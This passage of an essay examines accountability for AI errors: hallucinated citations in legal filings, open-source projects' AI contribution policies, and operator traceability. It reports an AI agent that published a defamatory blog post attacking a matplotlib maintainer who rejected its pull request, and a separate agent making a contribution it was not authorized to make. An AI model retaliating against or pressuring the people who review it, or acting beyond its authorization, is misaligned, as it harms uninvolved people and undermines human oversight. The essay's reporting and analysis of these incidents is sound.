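Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps the main record of these cases, a database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, along with a few in which AI use was only alleged. The database held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people who represented themselves.

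American cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Lawyers were also using AI much more, so the increase alone doesn't show that the penalties failed. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

The number of recorded cases depends on four things. If *N* is the number of filings prepared with AI, *e* the share of drafts with an invented citation, *c* the lawyers' catch rate and *d* the share of the remaining fakes that a court notices and records, then

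recorded cases = *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*) × *d*.

Penalties are supposed to raise *c*, the catch rate. The invented figures below show how the count can move the wrong way.

| | Filings prepared with AI | Drafts with an invented citation | Catch rate | Fakes that reach the court | Recorded cases, if courts notice half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10,000 | 5% | 60% | 200 | 100 |
| Year 2 | 40,000 | 5% | 80% | 400 | 200 |
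| Year 3 | 60,000 | 2% | 70% | 360 | 180 |

In the second year, lawyers check much better, but the count still doubles because four times as many filings involve AI. In the third year, they check less well, but the count falls because the software makes fewer mistakes.

The actual number of cases has started to fall. Charlotin's database has 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from the fourth up to late November. Part of the decline may be temporary, since cases reach the database late. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November but has only 117 from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions came from earlier quarters.

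Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI tools and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. In *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, the legal software company Clio calculated a rate of about one documented case for every 41,000 American cases filed since January 2023. But the 41,000 include cases in which nobody used AI, and the count leaves out fakes that nobody caught, as Clio acknowledges.

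The errors are also changing. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court observing that the problem is now often false quotations or false statements of law. An opponent can find out in a minute that a case doesn't exist, but has to read a real case to learn that it doesn't support the argument. If courts noticed only a quarter of the fakes in the third year of the example, the count would drop to 90 even though the filings hadn't improved.

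### Have the penalties worked?

After *Mata*, the software developer Simon Willison expected the publicity to "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake. Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) called that assumption naive. Some lawyers have repeated the mistake even after a warning. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised a court that it would not happen again and then cited nonexistent cases at the end of the next sentence.

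These stories show that penalties don't stop everyone. The database can't show how many people they did stop, because it doesn't include lawyers who read about *Mata* and then checked every citation. A court could learn more by checking every citation in a random sample of filings each year, whether or not anyone had complained. Software can already do the easy part of this checking: Charlotin has built an automated reference checker, and Hicks's organisation, the Free Law Project, offers free tools that compare citations with court records.

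Until somebody does this, we can't tell from the evidence whether the duty to check is a useful deterrent or a weak one. Either way, it establishes who has to correct an error, and sometimes who has to pay the people who found it.

### A rejected change to matplotlib

Anyone can read and copy open-source code and propose changes to it. Volunteers called maintainers review these proposals, known as pull requests. Matplotlib, an open-source Python library for drawing graphs, has about 130 million downloads a month. Its maintainer Scott Shambaugh, in a post quoted in jmason.ie's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), described a surge of poor contributions made with coding agents. Matplotlib had therefore begun to require a human in the loop for new code, meaning a person who could show that they understood the change.

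In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun sent matplotlib a small change to make it run faster. The account belonged to an agent running on the open-source software OpenClaw, according to Willison's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). Scott Shambaugh closed the request. Within about 40 minutes, according to Longterm Wiki, the agent published a blog post titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The 1,100-word post accused him of prejudice.

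The maintainers rejected code that might have worked because they had labelled the task a "good first issue", setting it aside for beginners. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he spent longer describing the task than it would have taken him to do it, so that a newcomer could learn from it. An agent gains nothing from that effort. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to accept from anybody.

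The attack persuaded some readers. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where people had linked directly to its blog. He had the time and knowledge to publish a reply the same day, but he warned that most future targets would not be able to.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously about a week later and called the project a "social experiment". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator denied requesting the post or reading it before publication. According to Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the operator had told the agent to blog often and, when it reported comments on its code, usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's personality file included instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down.

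Nobody can confirm the operator's account, but Shambaugh believes it and published an activity record that is consistent with it. The record shows that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and posted the attack eight hours in. But the operator's responsibility hardly depends on who chose the words, because the operator gave the agent a public blog, chose not to supervise it and left it running for six days after the attack.

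### What open-source projects require

The projects largely agree that a contributor must answer for their code. NumPy's *AI Policy* makes contributors responsible for everything they submit, however they produced it, and requires them to be able to explain it. Python's *Guidelines for using AI tools* similarly call for people to review the AI's work in detail and describe the change in their own words.

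They differ more on disclosure. NumPy requires contributors to say whether they used AI, while Python welcomes disclosure but does not require it. Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* includes a form with a question about AI use. The Carpentries' *Generative AI Contributions Policy*, from an organisation that teaches researchers to code, requires a line beginning "Assisted-by". Disclosure helps reviewers decide where to look more closely, but it depends on honesty, and a project that rejects AI work gives people a reason to hide it. Maintainers can also ask contributors questions to test whether they understand their work, and NumPy tries to protect that test by barring contributors from using AI to write their comments and descriptions.

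Many of the bans apply to agents but still let people use AI. Matplotlib and The Carpentries do not allow agents to contribute by themselves. MNE-Python, a project for analysing brain recordings, bars fully automated submissions and may block the accounts responsible. Matplotlib and The Carpentries also reject AI-generated solutions to beginners' tasks, as does silx's *Policy on generative AI*, on the grounds that easy tasks are valuable because people learn by doing them. mvlogics' *AI Usage Policy*, from a small project, is closer to an outright ban because it lets AI explain and check code but not write a whole pull request.

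On 23 February 2026, the NuttX operating system project began a vote on copying matplotlib's policy. One participant, Jehudi (2026), objected that submission by an agent was a natural next step and proposed penalising only low-value contributions. That would be fairer to people who supervise their agents well, but maintainers would have to review each contribution to judge its value, and the ban exists largely to avoid that work.

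Human review can stop agents as well as bad patches. The UK AI Security Institute reported an incident in 2026 in which a human reviewer stopped a contribution that an agent was not authorized to make.

### Who pays for the checking

| | Lawyer | Person without a lawyer | Open-source contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Real name on a professional register | Real name on the case | An account, possibly anonymous |
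| Main penalties | Fine, costs, suspension, bad publicity | Fine, costs, loss of the case | Rejection, ban, loss of reputation |
| Who looks for errors | Opponent and judge | Opponent and judge | Volunteer maintainer |
| Can that person recover the cost? | Sometimes | Sometimes, if the other side can pay | Hardly ever |

In a court case, the opposing side benefits from finding mistakes. In a New York foreclosure appeal described in NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, the lender's lawyers discovered that six cases cited in the other side's opening brief did not exist. That side's papers turned out to contain 23 fake citations. Checking such filings costs money. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that New York judge Linda Kevins warned that they waste the time and money of both the court and the opponent.

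Judges can move some of that cost back to the person who caused it. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a judge ordered an attorney to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the AI use. The judge had already ended the case as a penalty, so the attorney's client may have suffered too. A client can suffer even more in a criminal case. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that the lawyer's filing included police testimony that ChatGPT had invented.

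An open-source maintainer has no opposing party to help check submissions and nobody to bill for the work. If 30 strangers each submit an agent-written change that takes 20 minutes to review, volunteers spend ten hours reviewing, however quickly the agents wrote the changes. SunPy, a solar physics project, therefore bars contributors from treating its maintainers as the main filter for AI errors. The requirement that contributors understand a change before submitting it returns the first check to them. When they ignore it, maintainers can save the most time by closing the pull request unread, but this will also reject some good code.

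### When nobody can be traced

Somebody has to sign a court filing, so the judge has a person to question. Licensed professions can also find the person responsible. Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* predicts that if agents took actuaries' professional exams for them, the profession would quickly identify and discipline the people behind the agents. The open-source project Matplotlib could reject an agent's code and ban its account, but it had no register for identifying the operator, who remained anonymous even after apologising.

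Shambaugh contrasts this with another mistake, by the news site Ars Technica, which covered the dispute and published quotations from him that an AI tool had made up. The site retracted the article, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. The only penalty was to reputation, but readers knew whom to blame and what the publication had to do to regain their trust.

A missing operator matters most to people who never agreed to deal with the agent. Like the tenant with the wrong late fee, they need somebody to complain to. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 reported incidents and found that those in which agents worked more independently included cases of harm to people who had never used them.

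Shambaugh wants rules that would identify agents, make their owners traceable and hold operators liable, with platforms required to enforce them. Erbosoft's *more CoC material to avoid matplotlib-style shenanigans* adopts part of this for a small software project by limiting contributions to "identifiable human participants", though a small project can do little to verify an identity. A hosting platform could do more by requiring every agent's account to have a verified owner and disclosing the owner's name only after serious harm, which would let ordinary contributors keep their pseudonyms. People who run an agent on their own computers could still pass it off as a person, so the rule would work best against careless operators.

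### Does this create more moral crumple zones?

Blaming a named person can hide the part others played, as critics said of the Tempe driver's prosecution. The legal cases partly support this objection. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research that found error rates of 17% to 33% in AI research tools made for lawyers, even though these tools look up documents before answering. In the orders Vaquill describes, courts penalized lawyers and their firms but not the companies that sold the tools.

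But a lawyer who cites an invented case in a filing could usually have prevented the error by looking up the case and declining to sign. Unlike Claude Code's users, lawyers don't have to make this decision every few seconds. Most of these lawyers meet the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for moral responsibility.

Courts have also taken differences in control into account. A Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over one brief but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, the local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway. In 2023, a Colorado lawyer tried to make an intern his crumple zone by falsely blaming the intern for fake citations. He was suspended for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days. In *Mata*,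 the judge made the firm liable for the fine along with the two lawyers.

The objection will become stronger if false statements of law replace invented cases. Suppose a brief has 40 citations. Confirming that the cases exist takes 40 minutes at one minute each, but reading them to see whether they support the argument takes ten hours at 15 minutes each. A junior lawyer who gets the brief an hour before the deadline has time for the first check but not the second. If a court punished only the junior lawyer, it would be punishing them for a deadline that a partner set. The ABA's guidance on firm policies gives courts a basis for examining the responsibility of senior lawyers, but courts would need to ask who assigned the work and how long the junior lawyer had to do it.

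The matplotlib dispute went wrong in the opposite way. The operator had far more control than most people in a crumple zone, because they could have read the post before it appeared or shut the agent down at any time. Shambaugh had no control over the agent, yet his reputation suffered.
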